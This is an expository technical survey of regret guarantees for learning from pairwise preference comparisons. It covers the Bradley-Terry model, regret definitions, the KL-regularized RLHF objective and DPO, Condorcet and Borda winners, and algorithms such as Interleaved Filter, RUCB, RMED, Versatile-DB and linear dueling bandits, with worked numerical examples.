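# Regret guarantees for learning from preference comparisons, from dueling bandits to online reinforcement learning from human feedback

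## Learning from comparisons: the setting, the Bradley-Terry model and regret

A dueling bandit algorithm repeatedly offers people two options, records which one they prefer, and uses the answers to find the best option. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) introduced the version with a finite set of options. Its example is a search engine, newly installed for a customer, that has several ranking methods and must find the best one from clicks alone. Much the same mathematics now describes one way of training language models, in which annotators compare two answers to a prompt. Researchers judge such an algorithm by its regret, which is how far the options it tried fell short of the best option, summed over all rounds. A regret guarantee is a theorem that puts an upper limit on this total. The most important assumptions behind these theorems concern how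 people choose and what the algorithm can represent.

### From slot machines to duels

Learning from comparisons builds on the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and plays one per round. In each round, the gambler can play the machine with the best record so far (exploitation) or try another that might be better (exploration), but not both.

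Pure exploitation, or greedy sampling, acts on the best current estimate with no bonus for uncertainty, and it can settle permanently on the wrong option. Suppose machine A pays out 60% of the time and machine B 50%, and a gambler tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A loses and B wins. A gambler who always follows the better average will then never play A again, because A's average stays at zero and B's stays above it. In a fifth of all runs, the gambler therefore loses an average of 0.1 per round, relative to playing A, forever. The classical remedy is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable reward function that still fits the data. The learner does well if that function is right, and otherwise collects data that show it is wrong.

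In a standard bandit problem, the learner sees a numerical payout after each choice, but many applications have no payout to observe. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), gives this as the reason for studying comparisons. Yue, Broder and colleagues had in mind the taste of food and the quality of search results, neither of which has a natural unit. People can still say which of two dishes they like better, and a search engine can interleave two rankings in one list and record which ranking's results get more clicks. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument for language models: annotators find it easier to compare answers than to give them absolute scores.

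In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts agreed somewhat more about aesthetic quality when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. The rank correlation between one expert's ordering and the group's (1 would mean identical orderings) ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 across experts for comparisons, and from 0.714 to 0.870 for scores. The gain is modest, since those ranges overlap a good deal. Experts' inconsistent use of the rating scale was a bigger problem. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) was 10% for one expert and 81% for another. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found an advantage for comparisons, though in a small sample. Its eight participants compared image captions faster than they rated them, and agreed with one another more when comparing.

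What comparisons give up is information. Two awful options and two excellent ones can produce exactly the same answer.

### The duel and the Bradley-Terry model

In round t the learner (the algorithm) picks two options, a_t and b_t. A person compares them, and the learner sees y_t = 1 if a_t wins and y_t = 0 if b_t wins. Each comparison is called a duel, and the learner plays T of them. It may compare an option with itself, which yields no information but adds no regret if that option is the best one. In the contextual version, a context x_t, such as a search query or a prompt, arrives first, and the best option may depend on it. The answers are noisy, but a given pair in a given context has the same win probability every time, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

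Something has to connect these answers to quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, which gives every option a hidden reward r and sets

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If three options have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the best beats the middle one with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and the worst with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The middle one beats the worst with probability 0.731, because their rewards also differ by 1.

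Adding 100 to every reward leaves the differences and the win probabilities unchanged, so no number of duels could distinguish the rewards 102, 101 and 100 from 2, 1 and 0. With contexts the ambiguity is wider, because each context can have its own added constant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A second lemma shows that the ambiguity is harmless, because rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal language model. Doubling the rewards to 4, 2 and 0, however, changes the win probabilities to 0.881 and 0.982, so under the model, comparisons can reveal how much better one option is as well as which one is better.

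The Bradley-Terry model is a strong assumption about people. If someone picks a over b 73.1% of the time and b over c 73.1% of the time, then under the model they must pick a over c 88.1% of the time. The model also rules out cycles, in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c and c usually beats a. A general preference model instead allows any function that gives the probability that a beats b, without assuming a hidden reward. Bradley-Terry is a special case.

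A learner has to invert the formula to estimate rewards from win frequencies, which is hard where σ is flat. The slope of σ is 1/4 at a reward difference of zero and shrinks roughly like e^(−z) as the difference z grows. The slope constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the reward differences that can occur. If the rewards lie in a range of width R_max, κ is about e^(R_max). For the rewards 2, 1 and 0, κ is only 9.5. For rewards in [−5, 5], where R_max is 10, it is about 22,000. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses this figure to show how quickly κ becomes very large.

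With a reward gap of 10, the worse option wins about one duel in 22,000, and with a gap of 9, about one in 8,100. Telling those two gaps apart takes thousands of duels in which the same option nearly always wins. This is why many regret bounds include κ as a factor. It is less clear whether they need to, since a learner hardly needs a precise estimate for an option that loses that badly.

### Counting the shortfall

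With two options per round there is more than one sensible way to count. Write a* for the best option. Average regret charges for both options:

Σ_t [ r(a*) − (r(a_t) + r(b_t))/2 ].

Weak regret charges only for the better of the two:

Σ_t [ r(a*) − max{r(a_t), r(b_t)} ].

Weak regret suits a shopper who sees two products and buys the better one, while average regret suits a search page that mixes two rankings, where the user has to read both. Weak regret never exceeds average regret, so any upper bound on average regret also bounds weak regret.

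A third way avoids rewards and counts in win probabilities. The survey by Busa-Fekete and co-authors charges each option the probability that a* would beat it, minus one half, and averages over the pair:

Σ_t ½ [ (P(a* beats a_t) − ½) + (P(a* beats b_t) − ½) ].

Yue and colleagues take the sum without the factor of one half and call it strong regret. They read it as the share of users who would have preferred the best option to what they got. In the running example a single duel costs:

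| Rewards of the two options | Average regret | Weak regret | Regret in win probabilities (averaged) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.116 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.190 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.306 |

The duel between the two worse options has average regret 2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and weak regret 2 − 1 = 1. The duels in the third and fourth rows have the same average regret, although one is informative and the other compares an option with itself.

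Under the Bradley-Terry model, average regret and regret in win probabilities differ by at most a factor that grows in proportion to R_max, far more slowly than κ. For z between 0 and R_max, the curve σ(z) − ½ lies below the line z/4 and, because it bends downwards, above the straight line that joins its values at 0 and R_max. With R_max = 10, average regret is therefore between 4 and about 20 times regret in win probabilities.

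Without a hidden reward, only the win-probability version of regret is meaningful, and it still needs a winner to compare against. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) avoids this requirement by using best-response regret, which compares the learner's randomized choice of a pair in each round with whatever would do best against it. The comparator can therefore change from round to round. Other definitions of a winner without a reward appear with the proofs for finite sets of options.

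### What a bound on regret is worth

A learner that never improves incurs constant regret per round, so its total regret grows in proportion to T. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, which means the average regret per round goes to zero. With a bound of √T, total regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, or 0.001 per round. With a bound of log T, the total is at most about 14.

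If average regret is sublinear and there is a clear gap between the best option and the rest, the learner chooses the best option for both sides of the comparison in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, though it may still explore occasionally. Sublinear weak regret implies less, because only one of the two options has to be good.

Many people care less about the running total than about the sample complexity, which is the number of duels it takes to find a good option. A regret bound also bounds the sample complexity, because the best round is no worse than the average round. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in its analysis. If regret after T rounds is at most C√T, some round has a shortfall of at most C/√T, which is below ε once T reaches C²/ε². If regret is at most C log T, T/log T only needs to reach C/ε. For C = 10 and ε = 0.1,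 that means 10,000 rounds in the first case and about 650 in the second.

However, the learner has to know which round was the good one. It can pick a round at random, which makes its expected shortfall equal to the average, or it can use extra data to check the candidates, as Xie et al. suggest.

Conversely, a procedure that searches for the best option can be turned into a low-regret algorithm that explores first and then commits, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe. Suppose the search identifies the best option with probability at least 1 − 1/T. The learner runs the search, then duels the option it returns against itself from then on. With regret measured in win probabilities, each duel of the search adds at most 1. Committing to a wrong option adds at most T, but this happens with probability at most 1/T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. The expected regret is therefore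 at most the expected length of the search plus one.

### Language models and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies learning from comparisons to language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic recipe. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of its answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

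In the standard set-up, reinforcement learning from human feedback is much closer to a bandit problem than its name suggests. The prompt x is the context, the whole response y is a single action, and the response does not determine the next prompt. A policy π is a language model, which gives each response a probability π(y | x).

What is new is the objective. The model that comes out of instruction tuning serves as the reference policy π_ref, and training maximizes

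J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the two policies agree, and it grows as π favours responses that π_ref would rarely give. The penalty has a practical purpose, Rafailov and colleagues explain: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. A large β holds the policy close to the reference. Many theorists write η = 1/β instead.

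This objective has an exact solution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The check is brief. Solve this equation for r, put the result into J, and for each prompt J becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π = π*. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, call π* the Gibbs policy and define KL-regularized regret as the sum over rounds of J(π*) − J(π_t). By the calculation just given, each term equals β times the KL divergence from π_t to π*, averaged over prompts.

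Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 illustrate how much this definition differs from the earlier ones. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy plays the three options with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Always playing the best option has regret 0.41 per round, which is worse than the 0.31 of the untrained reference policy. At β = 0.1 the ranking reverses, and always playing the best option has regret below 0.00001, while the reference policy has regret 0.89. The second case is closer to practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites an optimal β of around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022.

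The growth rates of KL-regularized regret and average regret therefore measure different things and should be compared with care. Shrinking β as T grows turns a bound on KL-regularized regret into a bound on plain reward, as Xie and colleagues point out, but only if the bound does not grow exponentially in 1/β. The two regrets also differ in which responses they count. In the protocol of Wu and colleagues, the learned policy writes one response of each pair and the reference policy writes the other, but the regret counts only the learned policy's response, so the weaker reference policy adds no regret.

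The closed form for π* also leads to a shortcut. The older route fits a reward by maximum likelihood, minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l the one the annotator rejected. Reinforcement learning then optimizes the language model against that reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov's group, does both at once. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives

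r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy alone, averaged over the comparisons in the data:

L(π) = −E log σ( β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

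Each training step on this loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get the most weight.

All of this can use a fixed set of comparisons, in which case the training is offline. In online RLHF, the current policy writes new responses in each round, annotators (or another model) compare them, and the learner updates the policy before the next round. In 2025, Li and Yan described most existing implementations as offline. The regret theory is about online RLHF because that is the only setting where the learner chooses which comparisons to request.

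### Realizability

The second main assumption is realizability, which means that the class the learner searches contains the true function or the optimal policy. Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume that a given class of reward functions contains the true one. Saha and Krishnamurthy instead assume that the class contains the function that gives the win probabilities, an assumption that does not require a hidden reward. Xie and colleagues use a class of policies and assume that it contains the optimal policy π*. In practice, that class consists of all the policies that one network architecture can represent with different weights.

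The forms are related. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a class of rewards contains the true reward, applying σ to reward differences gives a class of preference functions that contains the true preference function. The policy version is also a condition on rewards, because the equation behind DPO recovers the reward from π*, up to a constant for each prompt.

Each of these assumptions is easy to violate. If the class contains only reward functions that rise or fall steadily with the length of an answer, but readers like medium-length answers best, then no function in the class is correct and more data will not help. A larger class can help. For a finite class of N candidates, Wang and colleagues prove bounds in which the size enters through log N, so going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles that logarithm. But no one can check that the class contains the true reward function,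 and Saha and Krishnamurthy note that sublinear best-response regret is impossible without realizability.

The two assumptions matter because a reward-based regret bound is stated in terms of the Bradley-Terry model's reward, and it reflects people's actual satisfaction only as far as that reward does. If people's choices do not come from such a reward, or the learner's class of reward functions does not contain it, the bound no longer guarantees that the learner ends up with what people like best.

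## Proofs for a finite set of options

Some guarantees do not assume a hidden reward. In the simplest form of the general preference model, there are K options and each pair has a fixed win probability. These probabilities form a K-by-K table that the learner can only sample. The table does not always determine which option is best, which is a problem to address before proving any guarantee.

### Four kinds of winner

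The following table gives the probability that the option in the row beats the option in the column.

| | A | B | C | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.675 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

A Condorcet winner beats every other option with probability above one half, and a Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options. Here, A is both. The Borda winner has the highest Borda score, which is the probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the other options. B is the Borda winner because it beats C with very high probability.

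A von Neumann winner is a randomized choice that wins at least half the time against every option. In this table, it always picks A, since any mixture containing B or C loses to A more often than it wins. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, credits the idea to Dudík and co-authors in 2015. The same idea is used for language models, where it is called a Nash equilibrium policy.

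If one entry changes so that C beats A with probability 0.6, the preferences form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. Each option beats exactly one other, so all three are Copeland winners. B still has the highest Borda score, at 0.675 against 0.5 for A and 0.325 for C. The von Neumann winner puts probability 9/13 on A and 2/13 on each of B and C. Against B, for example, it wins with probability (9 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.05)/13 = 0.5.

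Researchers disagree about which winner to look for. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, argue for the Condorcet winner because users offered A and B will mostly take A, so it hardly matters how the two fare against C. Gajane (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits*, prefers the Borda winner because one always exists and because errors in the estimated probabilities affect it less. A drawback is that Borda scores depend on which options are included. If C, which almost nobody prefers to B, is removed, A then leads B by 0.6 to 0.4.

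How often a Condorcet winner exists depends on the data. Zoghi's group used simulated clicks to estimate win probabilities for 64 search rankers, then looked at subsets of every size. At each size, more than 97% of the subsets had a Condorcet winner, but the share with a complete ranking from best to worst fell quickly as the subsets grew, because more of them contained cycles. Gajane notes that MSLR-WEB10k, another widely used search dataset, has no Condorcet winner.

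The choice of winner also determines how regret is measured. Condorcet regret is the regret in win probabilities defined earlier, with the Condorcet winner as a*. Borda regret uses differences in Borda score instead. In the table, duelling B against itself adds 0.1 per round to Condorcet regret and nothing to Borda regret, while duelling A against itself adds 0.075 to Borda regret and nothing to Condorcet regret, so no learner can make both sublinear there.

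Copeland regret measures how far the share of opponents beaten by the chosen options falls below the share beaten by the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) proves that this regret must grow at least logarithmically in the number of rounds T. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, point out that the Copeland winner is learnable only if win probabilities differ from one half by some minimum amount. An option that wins with probability 0.5001 gets full credit for beating its opponent, so a slight error in estimating that probability can reverse the result.

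### Interleaved Filter and its transitivity conditions

Call P(a beats b) − ½ the margin of a over b. Interleaved Filter, the algorithm of Yue and colleagues, needs three conditions on the margins:

- The options have a total order, in which each one beats everything below it.
- If a ranks above b and b above c, the margin of a over c is at least as large as the other two margins (strong stochastic transitivity).
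- The margin of a over c is also at most the sum of the other two (the stochastic triangle inequality).

Every Bradley-Terry model satisfies all three. The A, B, C table has a total order and satisfies the triangle inequality, since 0.1 ≤ 0.1 + 0.45, but it breaks strong transitivity, since 0.1 < 0.45. (No Bradley-Terry rewards fit it either, because they would need A to beat C about 97% of the time.)

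The algorithm works as follows.

1. Pick one option at random as the incumbent.
2. Duel the incumbent against each remaining option in turn. After t duels with an opponent, the confidence interval for the win rate is the observed rate plus or minus √(log(TK²)/t).
3. Drop any option once its interval shows that the incumbent is better.
4. When an interval shows that a challenger is better, drop the incumbent and promote the challenger. At the same moment, drop every option that has lost more than half its duels with the old incumbent, even if the evidence is weak. Then restart the counts.
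5. When one option is left, duel it against itself until round T.

The proof multiplies the regret per match by the number of matches. Telling apart two options with margin m takes about log(T)/m² duels, and the triangle inequality keeps the regret of each duel roughly in proportion to m, so a match adds regret of about log(T)/m. Under strong transitivity, the smallest relevant margin is that of the best option over the runner-up, Δ_min. Whenever an incumbent loses, the pruning in step 4 gives each option worse than that incumbent at least an even chance of being removed, so the expected number of matches is proportional to K, the number of options. Expected regret is therefore at most of order K log(T)/Δ_min, and Yue's group prove that no algorithm can improve on that order when the best option beats all the others by the same margin.

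With the win rates in the table, pruning can remove the best option, A. Suppose C is the first incumbent and T is a million. B wins 95% of its duels with C, so it replaces C after about 80 of them. A wins 60% of its duels with C, and after 80 of them it is still behind in 3 or 4% of runs. In those runs, pruning removes A, and the learner plays B for good. Averaged over the three possible first incumbents, this happens in roughly one run in a hundred, while the theorem's bound on the failure rate is one in a million. The probability of this mistake shrinks only like T^(−0.1), so expected regret grows about as fast as T^0.9 instead of log T.

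*Beat the Mean Bandit*, by Yue and Joachims, relaxes the condition by allowing preferences to violate strong transitivity up to a factor γ. The preferences in the table require γ = 0.45/0.1 = 4.5. The regret bound contains γ to the seventh power, here about 37,000. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) found, in the first version of their paper, that their sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers required γ of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3. The user also has to supply γ in advance, and too small a value can lead the algorithm to the Borda winner.

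### Relative upper confidence bound

Zoghi and colleagues assume only that a Condorcet winner exists. For each pair of options i and j, their algorithm, relative upper confidence bound (RUCB), computes an optimistic estimate u_ij of how often i beats j. The estimate is the observed win rate of i against j plus a bonus √(α ln t/N_ij), where N_ij is the number of duels between them and α is a setting of the algorithm.

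In each round, RUCB picks a champion c from the options that could still be the Condorcet winner, those with u_cj ≥ ½ for every j. It then picks the opponent with the highest optimistic chance of beating c. The champion's value against itself is ½, so it duels itself only when every other option's optimistic chance of beating it is at most ½.

To see why this limits wasted duels, suppose the champion is B and the opponent is C. RUCB chose C over A as the opponent, so C's optimistic chance of beating B must be at least A's, which is at least 0.6 if the confidence intervals are valid. C's true chance is 0.05, so the interval for that pair must be at least 0.55 wide. With α = 1, it is narrower than that after about 180 duels between B and C, even at round one million. Duels between A and B can continue for longer, as long as B's optimistic chance of beating A is at least 0.5. B's true chance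 is 0.4, so this can last for about 5,500 duels.

Applying this argument to every pair gives a bound of order K² log T, which the 2013 version proved. The 2014 version reaches K log T by having RUCB store the last option that was the sole remaining candidate. RUCB makes this option champion at least half the time until another option beats it on optimistic estimates. Once A has duelled itself, it remains the stored option. After that, there is on average at most one duel without A for each duel between A and a rival, and A has only K − 1 rivals. This result is surprising because the table has about K²/2 unknown entries.

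RUCB also does not need T as an input, whereas Interleaved Filter does. However, its regret bound, of order K log(T)/Δ_min², has a worse dependence on the margins, where Δ_min is now the Condorcet winner's smallest margin.

In experiments with 16, 32 and 64 rankers, RUCB had less than half the average regret of its closest competitor after 4.5 million rounds. The theorem does not explain that success, however. The researchers set α = 0.51, and the theorem's guarantee begins only after a waiting time of

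((4α − 1)K² / ((2α − 1)δ))^(1/(2α − 1))

rounds, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For α = 1, K = 3 and δ = 0.05 this is 540 rounds. For α = 0.51 and K = 16 it is more than 10^200.

### The least regret any algorithm can have

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, found the best possible constant in front of log T. They consider algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every table with a Condorcet winner. Such an algorithm must rule out every option i other than the winner by showing that i loses to some option. Let d(p) = p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p)), the KL divergence between a coin with bias p and a fair one. A duel that i wins with probability p yields d(p) units of evidence on average, and the algorithm needs about log T units for each i. If it stopped earlier, its regret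 would be too high on a similar table in which i is the Condorcet winner.

The algorithm can choose which opponent j to use for this, among those that beat i. Write Δ_i for the Condorcet winner's margin over i. In the long run, regret divided by log T is at least

Σ_i min_j (Δ_i + Δ_j) / (2 d(P(i beats j))).

In the A, B, C table, only duels against A can rule out B. This takes about 50 log T duels, each adding 0.05 to the regret, for 2.48 log T. Ruling out C with duels against A would add the same amount. But B beats C so often that ruling out C with duels against B adds only 0.20 log T, even though neither is the best option. The total regret is 2.69 log T, or about 37 over a million rounds.

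The same paper gives an algorithm, relative minimum empirical divergence (RMED), that attains the constant. For each option, it adds up the evidence, measured by d, that the option loses to some other option. An option remains a candidate as long as its total is within about log t of the lowest total. The simplest version duels the candidates mostly against the current favourite, which in this table would lead to almost twice the minimum regret. A refined version estimates which opponent can rule out each option with the least regret. The refinement may matter little in practice. In a test with 16 rankers, the favourite was usually that opponent, and when it was not, the difference in regret was below 1.2% on average.

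Komiyama's group also show that the lower bound stays the same if the algorithm knows that the options have a total order, so this knowledge does not reduce regret in the long run. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) extends the bound to learners that can ask for scores as well as comparisons. The plan with the least regret uses only one of the two kinds of feedback for each poor option.

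### Two ordinary bandit learners playing each other

Another approach uses two ordinary bandit learners instead of a specially designed algorithm. In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014), one learner picks the left option, the other picks the right, and whichever loses the duel records a loss of 1. The paper's analysis assumes hidden utilities. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) shows in a few lines that the idea also works for general preference tables.

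Suppose the learners pick x and y. Exactly one of them loses, so their losses add up to 1. If each had instead played some option k against the other's actual choice, their expected losses would have added up to

P(x beats k) + P(y beats k) = 2 − P(k beats x) − P(k beats y).

Subtracting this from 1 gives P(k beats x) + P(k beats y) − 1, which is twice the regret of the duel measured against k. So the duelling regret equals the average of the two learners' ordinary regrets, and any regret bound for an ordinary bandit learner also applies to the duelling regret.

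Each learner's losses depend on an opponent that is also learning, so they do not come from a fixed distribution. Standard optimistic algorithms assume a fixed distribution, so their guarantees do not apply. Algorithms for adversarial losses work for any sequence of losses, but their usual regret bound is of order √(KT), which is much worse than log T.

Saha and Gaillard solve this with a learner from Zimmert and Seldin that has both kinds of guarantee. Suppose the learner plays option k with probability p_k in round t. Its regret is at most a constant c times the sum of √(p_k/t) over all rounds and all options except the best. With a fixed Condorcet winner, the regret also equals the sum of p_k Δ_k over the same rounds and options. Twice the first expression minus the second is therefore an upper bound on the regret, and each term 2c√(p_k/t) − p_k Δ_k is at most c²/(tΔ_k), whatever p_k is.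 Summing these bounds over rounds and options shows that the regret grows at most in proportion to log T.

The resulting algorithm, Versatile-DB, has expected regret of at most 4√(KT) + 1 against the best fixed option in hindsight, for any sequence of preference tables. If the table is fixed and has a Condorcet winner, the regret is at most the sum of (4 log T + 12)/Δ_k over the other options, plus smaller terms. Neither bound requires telling the algorithm which case applies. The fixed-table bound was the first for general Condorcet tables with the right dependence on both K and the margins. RMED has a better constant as T goes to infinity, but its finite-time bound includes large extra terms in K² and 1/Δ_min².

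If an adversary tampers with some results, the regret bound rises by only 2C, where C measures the total amount of tampering. In simulations with ten options, Versatile-DB had the lowest regret of the five algorithms tested, though double Thompson sampling, which chooses options using random draws from a posterior distribution, sometimes came close. Most of the test tables came from a Bradley-Terry model, so these simulations provide little evidence about performance on tables like the one above.

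### Why Borda regret grows faster

Zoghi's group remark that finding a Borda winner needs no special method. A learner can treat each option as an arm in an ordinary bandit problem and play it by dueling it against a random opponent. This finds the winner, but half of the options shown are random opponents, which also count toward Borda regret.

Saha and colleagues studied Borda regret when an adversary may change the table in every round. Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, draws both options x and y from the same distribution q. If x wins, it gets a credit of 1/(K q(x) q(y)); otherwise it gets none. Wins in rarely drawn pairs earn more credit, which makes the credits correct on average. Options with high total credit become exponentially more likely to be drawn. Because a very small q(y) would make the credits highly variable, the algorithm draws a share γ of its choices uniformly.

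The proof bounds the regret, up to a factor of two, by

γT + log(K)/η + ηKT/γ,

where η is a learning rate. The first term is the price of the uniform draws, and the last comes from the variability of the credits. Setting γ = √(ηK) and then choosing the best η gives a regret of at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

No algorithm can do much better. To prove this, Saha's group split the options into a good half and a bad half. Options in the same half are evenly matched. Good options beat bad ones with probability 0.9, except for one, the Borda winner, which beats them with probability 0.9 + ε. Only duels between good and bad options can reveal the winner. Each such duel adds about 0.2 to the regret, and the learner needs about 1/ε² of them for each good option, so the search adds regret of order K/ε². A learner that stops searching incurs regret of about ε in every round, or εT in total. With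 ε = (K/T)^(1/3), the regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) in both cases.

The table in this construction never changes, so the T^(2/3) rate comes from the Borda objective and applies even when preferences are stable. Condorcet regret avoids this rate because a duel between two good options directly shows which is better. The A, B, C table is a small example of the same structure. B is the Borda winner because of its results against C, and every duel between B and C has a Borda regret of 0.225.

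If the Borda winner leads by a fixed gap Δ, regret can be logarithmic in T, but it grows like K/Δ², compared with K/Δ for ordinary bandits. The algorithm duels random pairs until one option's score is clearly the highest, then plays only that option. Dropping weak options along the way would not help, because each option's score is defined against all the options.

Showing more options at once does not change the rate either. Gajane lets the learner show m options and see only the winner, and proves upper and lower bounds with the same K^(1/3) T^(2/3) factor. The rate does change for weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options shown, because pairing an option with a random opponent then adds no regret. Hilgendorf proves a bound of order √(KT log K) for weak Borda regret against an adversary.

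### When there are too many options

Putting K = 3 and T = 1,000,000 into these results gives the following figures for the A, B, C table.

| Result | Assumption about preferences | Regret | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interleaved Filter | Total order, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | Condorcet | Does not apply |
| RUCB, with α = 1.1 | Fixed table with a Condorcet winner | Condorcet | At most 5,200 |
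| Versatile-DB | Fixed table with a Condorcet winner | Condorcet | At most 1,400 |
| Versatile-DB | None | Against the best fixed option | At most 6,900 |
| Lower bound (log T term only) | Fixed table with a Condorcet winner | Condorcet | About 37 |
| Dueling-EXP3 | None | Borda | At most 89,000 |

Over a million rounds, a learner that always duelled the wrong option against itself would have a Condorcet regret of 100,000 (playing B) or a Borda regret of 75,000 (playing A). The Condorcet bounds are below the first figure, so they are informative, though still well above the theoretical minimum. The Borda bound is above the second figure and becomes useful only over longer runs.

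All of these upper bounds grow with K, which can be very large. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. Regret in win probabilities cannot exceed T/2, so a bound of 4√(KT) is informative only once T is well above K. Continuous designs, such as the settings of a machine, have infinitely many options, and even a coarse grid of ten values for each of ten settings has ten billion.

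Better algorithms cannot remove this dependence on K, because the lower bounds also grow with K. In an arbitrary table, a duel between two options gives no information about a third, so the learner has to rule out every option separately. Avoiding this requires an assumption that links the options. An early example, which Hilgendorf describes, is a gradient method that Yue and Joachims published in 2009 for options that are points in d-dimensional space. It assumes a hidden utility that is strictly concave and so has a single peak. Its regret bound grows like √d · T^(3/4) and does not depend on the number of options.

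## Proofs for preferential Bayesian optimization and other structured rewards

If a machine design's reward is a weighted sum of its ten settings, the learner has to find ten weights instead of ten billion separate rewards, and every duel gives information about untried designs. Smooth rewards also help, because neighbouring designs then have similar rewards. Under either assumption, regret bounds depend on how complex the reward function can be and hardly at all on the number of options.

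### Linear rewards

In a linear model, each option is a vector a of d features with reward r(a) = θ·a, where the weight vector θ is unknown. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a beats b with probability σ(θ·(a − b)), which depends only on the difference between the two vectors. For example, if the reward is linear in temperature, a design at 70 degrees beats the same design at 60 as often as the design at 30 beats it at 20. A learner can therefore predict the second duel from many duels of the first kind alone.

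The learner estimates θ by maximum likelihood and tracks its past duels in a matrix V, the sum of (a − b)(a − b)ᵀ over those duels plus a small multiple of the identity. Its uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to the width √((a − b)ᵀV⁻¹(a − b)). After n duels whose differences all point in one direction, the width for a unit step in that direction is about 1/√n, regardless of which options were compared.

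*Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) studies a version of the problem in which every round brings a new set of options. According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, Saha's algorithm keeps all the options that could still be the best and duels the pair with the largest width. The algorithm of Bengs and co-authors (2022) first picks a leading option, then the rival with the highest optimistic estimate against it. Both algorithms have average regret of order κd√T, up to logarithmic factors.

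The bound is the product of two factors. The first is the sum of the widths of T duels, which is at most about √(dT) because a duel with a large width shrinks the widths of similar duels later. The second is the ratio of the error in an estimated reward difference to the width, which is at most about κ√d. The slope constant κ comes from converting win frequencies into rewards.

With d = 10 and rewards in [−5, 5], κd√T is about 220,000√T. Regret cannot exceed 10 per round, so even with a leading constant of one, the bound is informative only after about 480 million duels. That is still far fewer than the ten billion tests needed to try every design one by one, but κ accounts for nearly all of the 480 million.

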